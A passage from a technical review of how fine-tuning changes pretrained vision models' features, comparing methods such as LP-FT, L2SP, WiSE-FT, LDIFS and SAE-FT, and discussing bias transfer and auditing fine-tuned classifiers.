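The feature changes measured in a real network fit the proof less well. In the proof's two-layer network, features in directions missing from the training data don't change at all. In a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on animals, features moved almost as far for shifted images (0.0167 on average) as for familiar kinds (0.0188), probably because real images of both kinds share edges and textures. LP-FT moved the features by only about 0.001 in both cases, so its advantage could come from changing the encoder less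 overall rather than from avoiding the proof's mismatch between changed and unchanged features.

### Later tests on pretrained models

*A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) supports LP-FT in a setting where several organisations each fine-tune a shared model on their own images. When both methods were compared at the same training loss, LP-FT gave higher accuracy across all the organisations' data and changed the features less, so differences in how closely the models fit their training data can't explain the result. The CLIP benchmark lists LP-FT as LP-init-CE, which Huang and colleagues also used as a baseline. In that benchmark, it lost less probe accuracy on other datasets than ordinary fine-tuning did.

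However, a well-trained head does not always prevent damage. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used eight variants of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons and corrupted photographs. They fine-tuned a model on each variant separately and tested it on the other seven. The next table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the variants not used for fine-tuning. All the models in it are ViT-B/16s that already had heads trained on ImageNet.

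| Pretraining data | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT | Training only the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | +1.3 | +2.3 | +0.7 |
| ImageNet-21k | −5.5 | −2.6 | −0.3 |
| OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs | −38.0 | −36.9 | −2.0 |
| LAION-2B, two billion image-text pairs | −38.1 | −37.1 | −2.0 |

None of these heads started out random, so this is a weak test of what LP-FT adds. But it shows that full fine-tuning can do severe damage even without a randomly initialised head. The two models pretrained on the most data were the most accurate before fine-tuning and lost the most.

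Much of that loss came from the training settings. With a different optimiser (AdamW) and a learning rate of 0.00001 instead of 0.001, the LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1. CLIP also lost more accuracy when Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned it on smaller subsets of ImageNet.

The choice of measure can also make the damage look worse. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller ViT-B/32 version of OpenAI's CLIP on car models, its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from about 60% to 6%. Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned the same version on car models, but its probe accuracy on other datasets fell by only 1.6 points on average. The two teams used different training settings, so the results don't show how much of the ImageNet drop came from a mismatch between images and text. But they are a good reason not to interpret the 6% as a loss of nearly all the features needed for ImageNet.

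*DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA on DINOv3, a more recent model, for detecting manipulated photographs. With plenty of varied training data, full fine-tuning scored only 2.1 points lower than LoRA on unfamiliar test sets, but with little data it failed badly. The paper suggests that LoRA preserves more of DINOv3's general features, but infers this from the test scores. The failure with little data agrees with the theory of Kumar and colleagues, since fewer training images cover fewer directions and leave more of the test images outside them.

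*Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) fine-tuned a large DINOv3 model on 720,000 images to distinguish real photographs from generated ones. New linear probes were then tested on images from unfamiliar generators. Their accuracy stayed between 74.49% and 75.09% over ten passes through the data, compared with 75.03% for the original encoder. Here, heavy fine-tuning did not clearly improve or reduce accuracy under distribution shift.

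LP-FT may also be a poor choice when labelled images are scarce. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that it often reduced accuracy on the target task in such cases. The paper proposes a competing method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

### Features that separate the classes too well

Distortion mainly concerns familiar classes in unfamiliar images. For a new task, there is another potential problem: a network can learn to represent all images of a class so similarly that it loses the differences between them. Kornblith and colleagues studied this by training ResNet-50s on ImageNet with nine different losses. They measured class separation as:

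R² = 1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance between all images)

The distance between two images is one minus the cosine similarity of their features. If the average distance is 0.26 within a class and 0.40 overall, R² is 1 − 0.26/0.40 = 0.35. R² reaches 1 when all images of a class have features pointing in the same direction.

| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | R² | Probe accuracy, car models | Probe accuracy, bird species |
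|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 60.3% | 55.4% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 54.8% | 53.6% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 36.7% | 45.4% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 15.3% | 21.8% |

Across the loss functions, greater class separation went with lower probe accuracy on other datasets (a rank correlation of −0.93). This makes sense because a network that represents all sports cars alike, for example, can recognise the class "sports car" well but leaves a probe little information for telling one car model from another.

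Kornblith and colleagues also varied the temperature of the cosine softmax loss. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 increased R² from 0.56 to 0.77 and lowered probe accuracy on car models from 45.1% to 25.7%. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 77.6%, so testing only on the original task would not have revealed the drop.

The choice of loss made much less difference to accuracy on ImageNet's own classes under distribution shift. It also made little difference once the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on the new task: accuracy at recognising car models was between 91.2% and 91.8% for all nine losses. Tight classes are therefore mainly a problem when reusing a frozen encoder. These experiments varied the loss used in pretraining, so they suggest, but don't prove, that fine-tuning on narrow classes has the same effect.

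Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found a similar pattern across the layers of newly trained networks. In VGG-17, a CNN, a layer with tightly grouped classes had an error rate of 66% on new tasks, compared with 42% for an earlier, looser layer. But the tight layer was better at detecting images that belonged to none of the known classes. It misclassified 65% of them as familiar, compared with 88% for the looser layer.

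Harun and colleagues' method for loosening the encoder's class clusters reduced error on new tasks by 7.7 points in VGG-17 but by only 0.05 in a small ViT. The method also changes the normalisation layer, which alone made a difference of 10 points in VGG-17, so looser clusters may not fully explain the result. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) refines the idea for models pretrained without labels, linking good transfer from a few examples to low variation only along the directions that separate the new classes. Variation in other directions can remain.

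### When losing a feature helps

Losing a feature can also improve accuracy under distribution shift if the feature was a misleading clue. When Gentile and colleagues switched off directions for backgrounds in CLIP, its accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat rose by 9 points.

Ordinary fine-tuning won't necessarily remove a feature that responds to the background. If 95% of the waterbirds in the training photographs are on water, using the background lowers the training loss, so the gradient tends to strengthen that feature. The feature is more likely to fade if the training set also has many waterbirds on land.

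Weakening a feature can help with one task and harm another. Morelli and colleagues illustrate their fine-tuning method with a fire engine that CLIP mistakes for a pickup truck. The method is meant to strengthen the feature for ladders and weaken the one for red paint, since both vehicles can be red. Weakening the red-paint feature would help the model recognise a yellow fire engine but could make it harder to sort cars by colour later.

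Fine-tuning can also add misleading features. In a test from *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of heavily distorted images, a very large ViT became much more accurate after fine-tuning on the same distortions. The paper suggests that the model probably relied on features that people would not use. A dictionary might list these as new features, even if they were useless for other kinds of distortion.

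### Whether fewer concepts mean worse generalisation

Dorszewski and colleagues found fewer distinct neuron labels after fine-tuning, and Mukhoti and colleagues found lower probe accuracy on other tasks. The two teams studied different models and datasets, and neither measured both effects, so their results don't show whether the first causes the second.

Morelli and colleagues come closer to testing this, although their overlap measure does not count concepts. Weight averaging and a penalty on changes to the image vectors both kept more of CLIP's original dictionary entries active than standard fine-tuning did, and both are known to preserve more accuracy under distribution shift. But both methods also kept the overall arrangement of the images closer to the original, which could equally explain the better accuracy.

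An experiment by Hwang and colleagues shows that such a correlation can be misleading. In the models that lost the most accuracy, one part of the sixth layer had changed especially strongly. Freezing that part during fine-tuning did not prevent the loss, and the LAION-2B model's average drop in accuracy grew from 38.1 to 50.1 points.

Accuracy can also fall while the features remain largely intact. Hwang and colleagues cite Mai and colleagues (2024), who studied models fine-tuned on only some of their classes and found that most of the accuracy lost on the other classes came from badly calibrated output scores. Correcting the scores recovered much of that accuracy.

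A direct test would need many fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model, with different datasets, learning rates and training lengths:

1. Count the concepts in each version, using the same images, words and cut-off throughout.
2. Measure accuracy on new images of the training task, on the same classes under distribution shift, and on unrelated tasks with new probes.
3. Check whether the count predicts each kind of accuracy better than simpler measures do, such as CKA with the original model.
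4. Remove the directions for particular concepts from the original model, and compare the effect with removing random directions of similar strength.

The last step is needed to show cause and effect. If concepts matter individually, removing the directions for "library" and "bookcase" should make indoor scenes harder to classify but have little effect on bird recognition. If the count matters only as a sign of how much the encoder has changed, it should add little predictive power beyond CKA.

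## Fine-tuning methods that preserve more features

LP-FT trains the head first, which changes only the starting point for full fine-tuning. Other methods act throughout training or after it to keep the model close to its pretrained version. Some do this for the weights, and others for the activations or for the features that a sparse dictionary finds in the activations.

### Keeping the weights close

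L2SP, which Li, Grandvalet and Davoine proposed in 2018, adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here θ is the encoder's current weights, θ₀ is its pretrained weights and λ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty's gradient is 2λ(θ − θ₀), so the further a weight has moved from its pretrained value, the harder the penalty pulls it back. Ordinary weight decay pulls weights towards zero instead.

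In the 2023 CLIP benchmark, L2SP prevented almost two thirds of the average loss on other datasets, but it also lowered accuracy on the new task, sometimes by a lot. Accuracy on textures was 73.0% with L2SP and 77.2% without it. On traffic signs, when the head started as a trained probe, L2SP lowered accuracy from 98.5% to 95.0%, more than tripling the number of errors.

Mukhoti and colleagues point out that the distance between weights is a crude measure of how much a network's computation has changed. Suppose one layer multiplies a positive input by 3 and the next multiplies the result by 4. Changing these weights to 6 and 2 leaves the output the same, but the squared distance ‖θ − θ₀‖² is 9 + 4 = 13. Changing only the 4 to a 3 instead lowers the output by a quarter, but the squared distance is 1.

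WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022, leaves training as it is and mixes the two models afterwards:

θ = αθ₀ + (1 − α)θ_f

Here θ_f stands for the fine-tuned weights. With α = 0.5, a weight that moved from 0.20 to 0.30 becomes 0.25. The method needs no further training, so researchers can try several values of α and keep the one that works best on validation images.

Because networks are non-linear, averaging two models' weights gives a different result from averaging their outputs. Morelli and colleagues compared the two methods after fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet. The weight-averaged model had a CKA of 0.83 with the original, while averaging the two models' image vectors gave 0.67.

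WiSE-FT helps less when the new task requires a large change to the model. Mukhoti and colleagues applied it to CLIP models after ordinary fine-tuning and measured the average drop in probe accuracy on five other datasets. WiSE-FT reduced this drop from 5.6 to 1.2 points for models fine-tuned on satellite images, but only from 11.0 to 7.2 points for models fine-tuned on house numbers. The researchers chose α to maximize accuracy on the new task, and the pretrained model is poor at reading house numbers, so the best mixture probably gave the pretrained model little weight.

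### Keeping the activations close

Mukhoti and colleagues designed LDIFS (ℓ₂ distance in feature space) to penalise changes in what the encoder computes, whatever happens to its weights:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · average of ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀(x)‖²

The average is over the training images. Φ(x) is a list of activations from five points spread through the encoder, and Φ₀(x) is the same list from the pretrained model. In CLIP's ViT-B/32, each point has 50 tokens of 768 numbers, or 38,400 numbers in total, so the full list has 192,000. LDIFS scales the vector of activations from each point to length 1.

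For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. If fine-tuning lowers the similarity to 0.99 at all five points, the squared distances add up to 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. The researchers used λ = 10, so the penalty is 1, about the same as the cross-entropy for an image when the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.37. They chose this λ because it generally gave the best validation accuracy on the new tasks, not because it limited forgetting.

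The next table compares LDIFS with ordinary fine-tuning on the benchmark's ten tasks. The LDIFS runs started with a trained probe as the head, and all figures are probe accuracies.

| Fine-tuned on | Accuracy on this task, ordinary | Accuracy on this task, LDIFS | Mean change on other datasets, ordinary | Mean change on other datasets, LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | 83.5% | 85.3% | −1.6 | −0.2 |
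| CIFAR-10 | 97.7% | 97.2% | −1.6 | +1.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.6% | 89.0% | −1.0 | +0.9 |
| Textures (DTD) | 77.2% | 75.3% | −3.0 | +0.5 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 98.8% | 98.2% | −5.7 | +1.3 |
| Traffic signs | 98.5% | 97.8% | −5.9 | +1.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 99.7% | 99.5% | −8.8 | +2.6 |
| Aerial scenes | 95.8% | 95.1% | −3.8 | +0.9 |
| House numbers | 97.3% | 97.0% | −11.1 | −0.3 |
| ImageNet | 82.0% | 82.2% | −1.3 | +0.4 |
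| Mean | 91.9% | 91.7% | −4.4 | +0.9 |

After fine-tuning on satellite images with LDIFS, probe accuracy rose on all eight other datasets, including by 1.1 points on CIFAR-100, where ordinary fine-tuning had lowered it by 9.8 points. An average gain can still include losses on individual datasets. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, accuracy on car models fell by 1.3 points, while a 4.9-point gain on house numbers raised the average.

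LDIFS did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on seven of the ten new tasks, by 0.7 points on average. Part of this gap may come from the methods' different starting heads. When both methods started from CLIP's text vectors, LDIFS averaged 92.0% on the new tasks and still gained 0.5 points on other tasks.

LDIFS also worked on other pretrained models that the researchers fine-tuned on ImageNet. For a ViT-Base DINOv2, it turned a loss of 2.7 points into a gain of 0.1. For the masked autoencoder, it cut the loss from 5.1 points to 0.9. These results are from 2023, and Huang and colleagues have since improved on LDIFS for satellite images.

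### Learning several tasks in a row

Small losses could add up when a model is fine-tuned several times. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this with three sequences of three tasks each. The table shows the final probe accuracies for the first sequence: house numbers, then CIFAR-10, then aerial scenes.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Aerial scenes | Mean change on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
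| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | −5.1 |
| L2SP, head trained first | 91.9% | 97.3% | 93.4% | 0.0 |
| LDIFS, head trained first | 96.7% | 97.4% | 95.0% | +0.1 |
| Retraining on all the data so far | 97.0% | 97.8% | 95.2% | −4.7 |

Retraining on all the data so far, a common reference for the best achievable result, protects the tasks in the sequence. But it loses almost as much accuracy on the other datasets as ordinary fine-tuning does, because neither the training data nor the loss represents them. The pattern was the same in the other two sequences, where LDIFS changed accuracy on the other datasets by −0.2 and +0.2 points, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by nearly 5. Five older methods for learning tasks in sequence lost between 2.8 and 4.2 points on these datasets.

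### Why the last layer alone may not be enough

On satellite images, Mukhoti and colleagues tried a simpler penalty that compares only the last layer's activations. It preserved much less probe accuracy than the five-layer version, and the distance over all five layers stayed large.

Fine-tuning can change a network's early layers without changing its last-layer activations on the training images. Suppose an early layer has one neuron for green and one for rough texture, and a last-layer neuron adds them up. In the satellite images used for training, everything green is also rough, so both early neurons are at 1 and the sum is 2. Fine-tuning then doubles the response to green and removes the response to roughness. The sum is still 2 for every satellite image, so a penalty on changes to the last layer's activations stays at zero. But a smooth green car now gives 2 instead of 1, and a rough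 grey wall gives 0 instead of 1. A penalty on changes to the early layer's activations would have discouraged this, because they went from (1, 1) to (2, 0) on the satellite images.

Morelli and colleagues nevertheless got good results with an L2 penalty on CLIP's final image vector alone. They fine-tuned on ImageNet, whose varied images may explain the difference. ImageNet contains smooth green things and rough grey ones, so the change in the example would increase a last-layer penalty. If this explanation is right, penalties on early layers matter most for narrow datasets. But the two teams' penalties also differ in scale and detail, and neither team tested both versions on both kinds of data.

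### SAE-FT

A penalty on activations resists every change in them, including the strengthening of a feature that the new task needs. In May 2026, Morelli and colleagues proposed SAE-FT, which uses a sparse autoencoder to permit some changes and discourage others. It works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the original CLIP and train a Top-k sparse autoencoder on the resulting image vectors. The autoencoder then stays fixed.
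2. For each batch, pass the images through the model in training and through a frozen copy of the original. This gives two vectors per image, r and r₀.
3. Use the autoencoder to convert them into two sets of entry activations, s and s₀.
4. Calculate the cross-entropy from r, add two penalties, and update the image encoder and its head.

The finished classifier needs neither the autoencoder nor the frozen copy. The penalties are:

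residual = ‖(r − r₀) − D(s − s₀)‖²

addition = (1/p) × the sum of |sₖ| over all entries k that are inactive in s₀

D is the decoder matrix and p is the number of dictionary entries. Each penalty has its own weight in the loss.

The residual term in SAE-FT penalizes changes to the part of each image vector that the dictionary fails to capture, while letting the captured part change. Since Ds is the autoencoder's approximation of r, the term equals ‖(r − Ds) − (r₀ − Ds₀)‖², the squared change in the approximation error. Morelli and colleagues describe the term as keeping changes within the span of the dictionary, but that can't be the whole explanation, because 2,048 directions in a 512-dimensional space can normally combine into any vector.

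The addition term penalises only entries that were inactive for the same image in the original model. It also protects the old entries because the number of active entries is fixed. For example, an autoencoder that keeps three entries per image might show that the original CLIP describes a fire engine with red paint at 0.8, wheels at 0.5 and a ladder at 0.3. If fine-tuning weakens red paint until "window" replaces it, "window" incurs a penalty. The loss therefore favours keeping the same three entries and changing only their strengths, such as by lowering red paint to 0.3 and raising the ladder to 0.8. In an autoencoder without a fixed number of active entries, red paint could disappear without a replacement, and the addition term would stay at zero.

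The red paint entry can still become very weak under this term, because its activation only has to exceed that of the strongest excluded entry. The penalty is also small when a newly included entry has a tiny activation. The term protects entries only in the images for which they were active. In a bird classifier, it would discourage a violin entry from becoming active on bird photographs, but it would not help keep that entry active on photographs of violins.

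After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the SAE-FT model had a feature overlap of 0.78 with the original CLIP, compared with 0.67 for the model trained with the L2 penalty. This is weak evidence that SAE-FT retains more concepts, because its addition term directly trains the model to keep the same entries active. The entropy of the activations, which measures how evenly they are spread over the active entries, is more informative. It was 2.63 in the original CLIP, 2.60 with the L2 penalty and 2.36 with SAE-FT. With natural logarithms, the drop from 2.63 to 2.36 corresponds to going from about 14 equally strong entries to about 11, so the SAE-FT model relied more heavily on a few of the existing features.

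### SAE-FT compared with simpler methods

Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and tested it on four shifted versions: artistic renditions, sketches, photographs that are hard for ImageNet models, and a newly collected test set. They also tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without further training, using CLIP's text vectors as the classifier.

CaRot and StarFT, two methods in the table not discussed earlier, update both the image and text encoders. CaRot trains the model to match a running average of its own earlier versions. StarFT uses text from a language model to discourage reliance on misleading features.

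| Method | ImageNet | Mean of four shifted versions | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 59.5% | 90.8% | 68.2% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 87.7% | 63.6% |
| FLYP | 82.6% | 60.6% | 90.0% | 64.2% |
| CaRot | 83.1% | 63.7% | 91.1% | 66.7% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% | 91.2% | 69.6% |
| StarFT | 82.9% | 64.4% | 91.4% | 69.0% |
| L2 penalty on the image vector | 82.8% | 64.5% | 91.9% | 70.4% |
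| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 91.9% | 71.2% |

Preserving features clearly improves performance here. SAE-FT beats standard fine-tuning both on ImageNet itself and on the shifted versions, where it leads by 5.5 points. But the plain L2 penalty achieves nearly all of this improvement without a dictionary, and Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that SAE-FT's additional gain is marginal. They took most of the other methods' results from earlier papers, so a lead of a few tenths of a point over WiSE-FT or StarFT could come from differences in the set-up. With the larger ViT-L/14, StarFT was slightly ahead on the shifted versions, with 76.2% to SAE-FT's 76.0%.

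The CIFAR results don't show how well SAE-FT preserves concepts outside ImageNet. ImageNet's classes cover those of both CIFAR datasets, which is why Mukhoti and colleagues left CIFAR out when they measured what models had forgotten after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The results are also zero-shot accuracies, which can fall without any loss in the encoder.

SAE-FT needs few computing resources. For ImageNet, storing the image vectors and training the autoencoder took about 70 minutes on one GPU, and the ten passes of fine-tuning took about 18 hours. Keeping the frozen copy uses about 9% more memory than standard fine-tuning, though the L2 penalty also requires this copy.

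The greater practical drawback is that the results depend on the dictionary's settings. When Morelli and colleagues doubled the number of active entries from 16 to 32, accuracy on artistic renditions fell from 78.5% to 72.0%, close to the 71.3% of standard fine-tuning. Halving or doubling the dictionary's size lowered accuracy to 76.0%. They did not readjust the penalties in these tests, so some of the drop may be avoidable.

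### Choosing which features to lose

All these methods take the pretrained model as the standard, but some of its features are misleading on the new task. *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* (Yang, Huang and Wei, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of problem. Rare features, such as the neck colour of a particular bird, are useful for the new task but poorly developed in the pretrained model. Spuriously correlated features are linked to the wrong class by the pretraining data. In one example, a fine-tuned model identified a bird correctly from patches of its head and tail, but changed its answer when the researchers added a patch containing a bird feeder.

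Concept-Tuning adds a loss for each problem. The first loss matches similar patches across two images, such as neck with neck, then makes the matched patches more alike if the images belong to the same class and less alike if they don't. The second uses front-door adjustment, a technique from causal statistics for estimating an effect when a hidden factor influences both the cause and the outcome. Here, the hidden factor is the pretraining data. Concept-Tuning implements the adjustment with attention modules that weight channels and patches, plus a term that limits how much information passes from the full set of features to the prediction.

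Yang and colleagues reported that Concept-Tuning improved on earlier fine-tuning methods by up to 4.76%. As evidence that pretrained features can do harm, they reported that 3.08% of bird photographs were classified correctly by a network trained from scratch but not by a fine-tuned one. This figure is hard to interpret on its own, because any two networks make some different mistakes. Concept-Tuning may also reduce performance on other tasks, since its first loss makes images of a class more alike, and Kornblith and colleagues found that tightly grouped classes are associated with lower probe accuracy on other tasks.

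In March 2026, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, took a more direct approach and specified which parts of an image the model should use. A language model lists visual concepts for each class, such as "long beak" for a bird, and a segmentation model marks them in the training images. The list may include useful surroundings, such as water for a duck. Training then adjusts the classifier's relevance map, which divides the score for a class among the image patches according to their contribution. The loss has three parts:

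- The first is low when patches that contain a listed concept have high relevance.
- The second is low when all other patches have low relevance.
- The third is cross-entropy with the model's own current prediction as the target, which keeps its answers stable.

The method needs few images. Elisha and colleagues used 1,500, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes, to fine-tune three vision transformers and a CNN that could already classify all 1,000 classes. They then tested the models separately on the classes used for fine-tuning and on the other 500. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

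| Test images | Classes used for fine-tuning | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Photographs that are hard for ImageNet models (ImageNet-A) | +7.3 | +8.0 |
| Objects in unusual positions and places (ObjectNet) | +6.1 | +6.5 |
| Artistic renditions | +4.5 | +2.5 |
| Sketches | +2.4 | +0.8 |

On the two sets with misleading backgrounds or viewpoints, the gains were as large for the other 500 classes. The models had therefore learned something more general than where to look for the beak of a particular species. The gains for renditions and sketches carried over less well. (Absolute accuracies differ between the paper's own tables, with the ViT-Base reaching 54% on ObjectNet in one and about 42% in others, so only comparisons within a table are reliable.)

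Most of the benefit on the hard photographs came from suppressing the wrong regions. In an experiment with ViT-Base, the full method raised accuracy on these photographs from 16.1% to 24.1%. Accuracy was still 24.1% without the part of the loss that promotes the listed concepts, but only 19.1% without the part that suppresses everything else.

Relevance maps show only what a model uses, so these results don't establish that the models lost their background features. Elisha and colleagues did not probe the encoder for background information or test it on unrelated tasks.

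### The price of preserving features

Preserving every pretrained feature could prevent a model from learning new ones that the task needs. House numbers are a good test because a probe on the original CLIP classifies them with only 65.5% accuracy. Mukhoti and colleagues found that three methods that freeze the encoder and train small additions reached 67% to 70%, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 97.3%, so the encoder had to change a great deal. LDIFS still reached 97.0% and L2SP 96.5%, which shows that even fairly strong penalties did not block the new ability.

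The drawback is easier to see on iWildCam, a collection of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The original CLIP has an F1 score of only 8.7 out of 100 on it.

| Method | F1 score, familiar conditions | F1 score, shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| WiSE-FT, best mixture | 44.8 | 33.1 |
| L2 penalty on the image vector | 48.1 | 34.7 |
| SAE-FT | 49.6 | 38.1 |

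WiSE-FT helped a lot on ImageNet but does worse than standard fine-tuning on both tests here, because it mixes in the weights of a pretrained model that was poor at the task. The L2 penalty also loses its advantage under distribution shift. SAE-FT does best, which Morelli and colleagues attribute to it letting the model re-weight features. Its score under shifted conditions varied by 1.6 points between runs, so the size of its lead is uncertain, but a more selective penalty seems worth the extra effort on this dataset.

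None of these experiments covers medical images far from the pretraining data, where the objection should be strongest. Suppose the original CLIP gives two kinds of blood cell the same image vector, with an active entry for "purple". An L2 penalty discourages any change that separates them, so the user would have to weaken it. SAE-FT would let the model make "purple" strong for one kind of cell and weak for the other with almost no penalty. That would solve the task, but the entry would then partly stand for the cell type, and anyone who relied on its old label would misread the model.

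The evidence supports the other half of the objection, which concerns unwanted features. Mukhoti and colleagues warn that LDIFS can carry a pretrained model's biases into the fine-tuned one. SAE-FT discourages new shortcuts but places no limit on strengthening an old one, such as a background feature that was already active. Choosing the penalty by validation accuracy won't reveal the problem if the validation images contain the same shortcut.

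Concept-guided fine-tuning improved accuracy by reducing the model's reliance on backgrounds, and it did not lower average accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. But it requires knowing which features the model should rely on. For medical and satellite images, a general language model may give an imprecise or incomplete list of concepts, so Elisha and colleagues recommend using specialised language models or lists written by experts.

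## Auditing a fine-tuned vision model

An auditor of a vision model wants to know which concepts it encodes and which of them affect its decisions, including any that shouldn't. Findings from a pretrained model may not apply to every classifier that people build from it by full fine-tuning. The model may still encode a concept that seems to have disappeared, but in a different place, and it may keep a bias that people expected training to remove.

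### Why old findings may not apply

If the developer froze the encoder and trained only a new head, everything the auditor learned about the encoder's activations still holds, although the new head may use them differently. After full fine-tuning, those findings may no longer hold. Full fine-tuning changed the labels of nearly half the units in AlexNet, rotated the gorilla model's direction for sex, and left the dictionary that Morelli and colleagues had trained on the original CLIP a poor fit for the new activations.

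Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model to classify photographs of moles, and its doctors often placed a ruler next to the suspicious ones. The hospital has a readout vector from an audit of the pretrained model that returns 1 if a picture contains a ruler and 0 if not, and it flags any picture that scores above 0.5. Fine-tuning then rotates the ruler's feature vector, without shortening it, until its cosine similarity with the old readout vector drops from 1 to 0.25. The readout now returns 0.25 for every ruler, so no pictures are flagged. The hospital could conclude that its classifier no longer encodes rulers, although a new probe would find them as easily as before.

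This is the readout misalignment that Masip and colleagues describe. Fine-tuning can also cause false alarms, for example by turning the feature for skin creases towards the old readout vector. But missed detections are more dangerous, because an auditor can mistake them for evidence that the feature is absent.

### Biases that survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may leave in place features that the new task doesn't need. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses a linear classifier to explain why. As in the network that Kumar and colleagues analysed, training changes the classifier only along directions that occur in the training images. If the pretrained classifier has a weight of 5 on a pattern that is absent from the new images, the weight will still be 5 after fine-tuning, apart from any weight decay. Suppose an image has a score of −2.2, which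 the classifier converts into a probability of 0.10. Adding the pattern at a strength of 1 raises the score to 2.8 and the probability to 0.94.

To test this in real networks, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the photographs in ImageNet's dog classes (118 of its 1,000) and left the labels unchanged. They trained ResNet-18s on these images and then adapted them to other datasets that contained no squares. Next, they added a square to test images that each network had classified correctly and measured the share it now got wrong. A square can also cause errors by covering part of the object, so they compared the results with those of networks pretrained on images without squares.

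Other experiments tested more natural biases. In one, the pretraining photographs always showed people with dogs but never with cats. In another, the network learned to tell old faces from young ones using 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. The last experiment left ImageNet as it was but added a chain-link pattern or a yellow circle to the test images, because ordinary ImageNet models associate these with fences and tennis balls.

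| Bias from pretraining | New training data | Only the head trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow squares on dogs | No squares | Persists | Persists, but is weaker |
| Yellow squares on dogs | Squares spread evenly over all classes | Partly persists | Disappears |
| People with dogs, never with cats | Dogs and cats without people | Persists | Persists |
| Men old, women young | 2,500 faces in each of the four groups | Persists | Persists |
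| Chain-link pattern, yellow circle | CIFAR-10, which has no fences or tennis balls | Persists | Persists |

The last row is the most relevant to auditors because nobody planted the bias. The chain-link pattern pushed the fine-tuned networks' predictions towards particular CIFAR-10 classes but hardly affected networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch, so the sensitivity came from pretraining. The pattern had a similar effect on networks fine-tuned on bird species, flowers, food and scenes.

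Balancing the new data removed the yellow square's influence when all layers could change, but not the link between gender and age, possibly because a network can ignore a yellow square without losing accuracy, whereas hair and skin carry information about both age and gender. So a balanced fine-tuning set is not enough to show that a model is free of a bias.

The strength of a bias in the pretrained model also poorly predicted its strength after adaptation. Adding squares to more of the dog photographs made the pretrained network more sensitive to the squares, but the networks adapted from it showed no clear trend. A bias that looks minor in an audit of the pretrained model may therefore still matter in a classifier built on that model.

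These experiments mostly used ResNet-18, a small network by current standards. When Salman and colleagues planted the square in other architectures and fine-tuned all their layers on CIFAR-10, those networks seemed more resistant to the bias than ResNet-18. When they trained only the head, the bias persisted in every network. A large vision transformer may not keep every bias to the same degree.

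Later evidence is less direct. In 2023, Yang and colleagues blamed pretraining for their fine-tuned classifier's mistaken reliance on a bird feeder, but the network could have learned this shortcut from the bird photographs themselves. In 2026, Elisha and colleagues achieved gains by suppressing irrelevant regions, which suggests that recent classifiers still depend on such regions, whatever the source of that dependence.

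### Tracking texture and brightness in prostate scans

Medical models need audits of this kind. The pretrained weights of one recent model, *ProFound* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), are public, so an auditor can directly compare its features before and after fine-tuning. The researchers trained ProFound on 8,893 sets of prostate MRI scans from 5,000 patients by hiding parts of each scan and having the network reconstruct them. Each set contained one scan from each of three MRI techniques. They built a vision transformer version and a CNN version, then adapted both to tasks such as outlining tumours and predicting how suspicious a radiologist would find a scan.

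Freezing ProFound's encoder would let an audit of its activations carry over to each of these tasks, but the effect on performance varies greatly by task. The transformer with a frozen encoder outlined the prostate and the structures around it better than any other model compared, with an overlap score of 0.931 out of 1. For separating suspicious scans from the rest, however, full fine-tuning raised the CNN's AUROC from 0.507, which is close to guessing, to 0.761, and the transformer's from 0.674 to 0.756. A developer would have good reason to change the encoder for this second task, and would then need a new audit.

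Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Fine-Tuning Changes*, examined how fine-tuning changes such an encoder. They presented the study in July 2026 at a conference on deep learning in medical imaging. Instead of neuron labels or dictionary entries, they used radiomic features, which are numbers computed from a scan by fixed formulas, such as its average brightness or the coarseness of its texture. The method has three steps:

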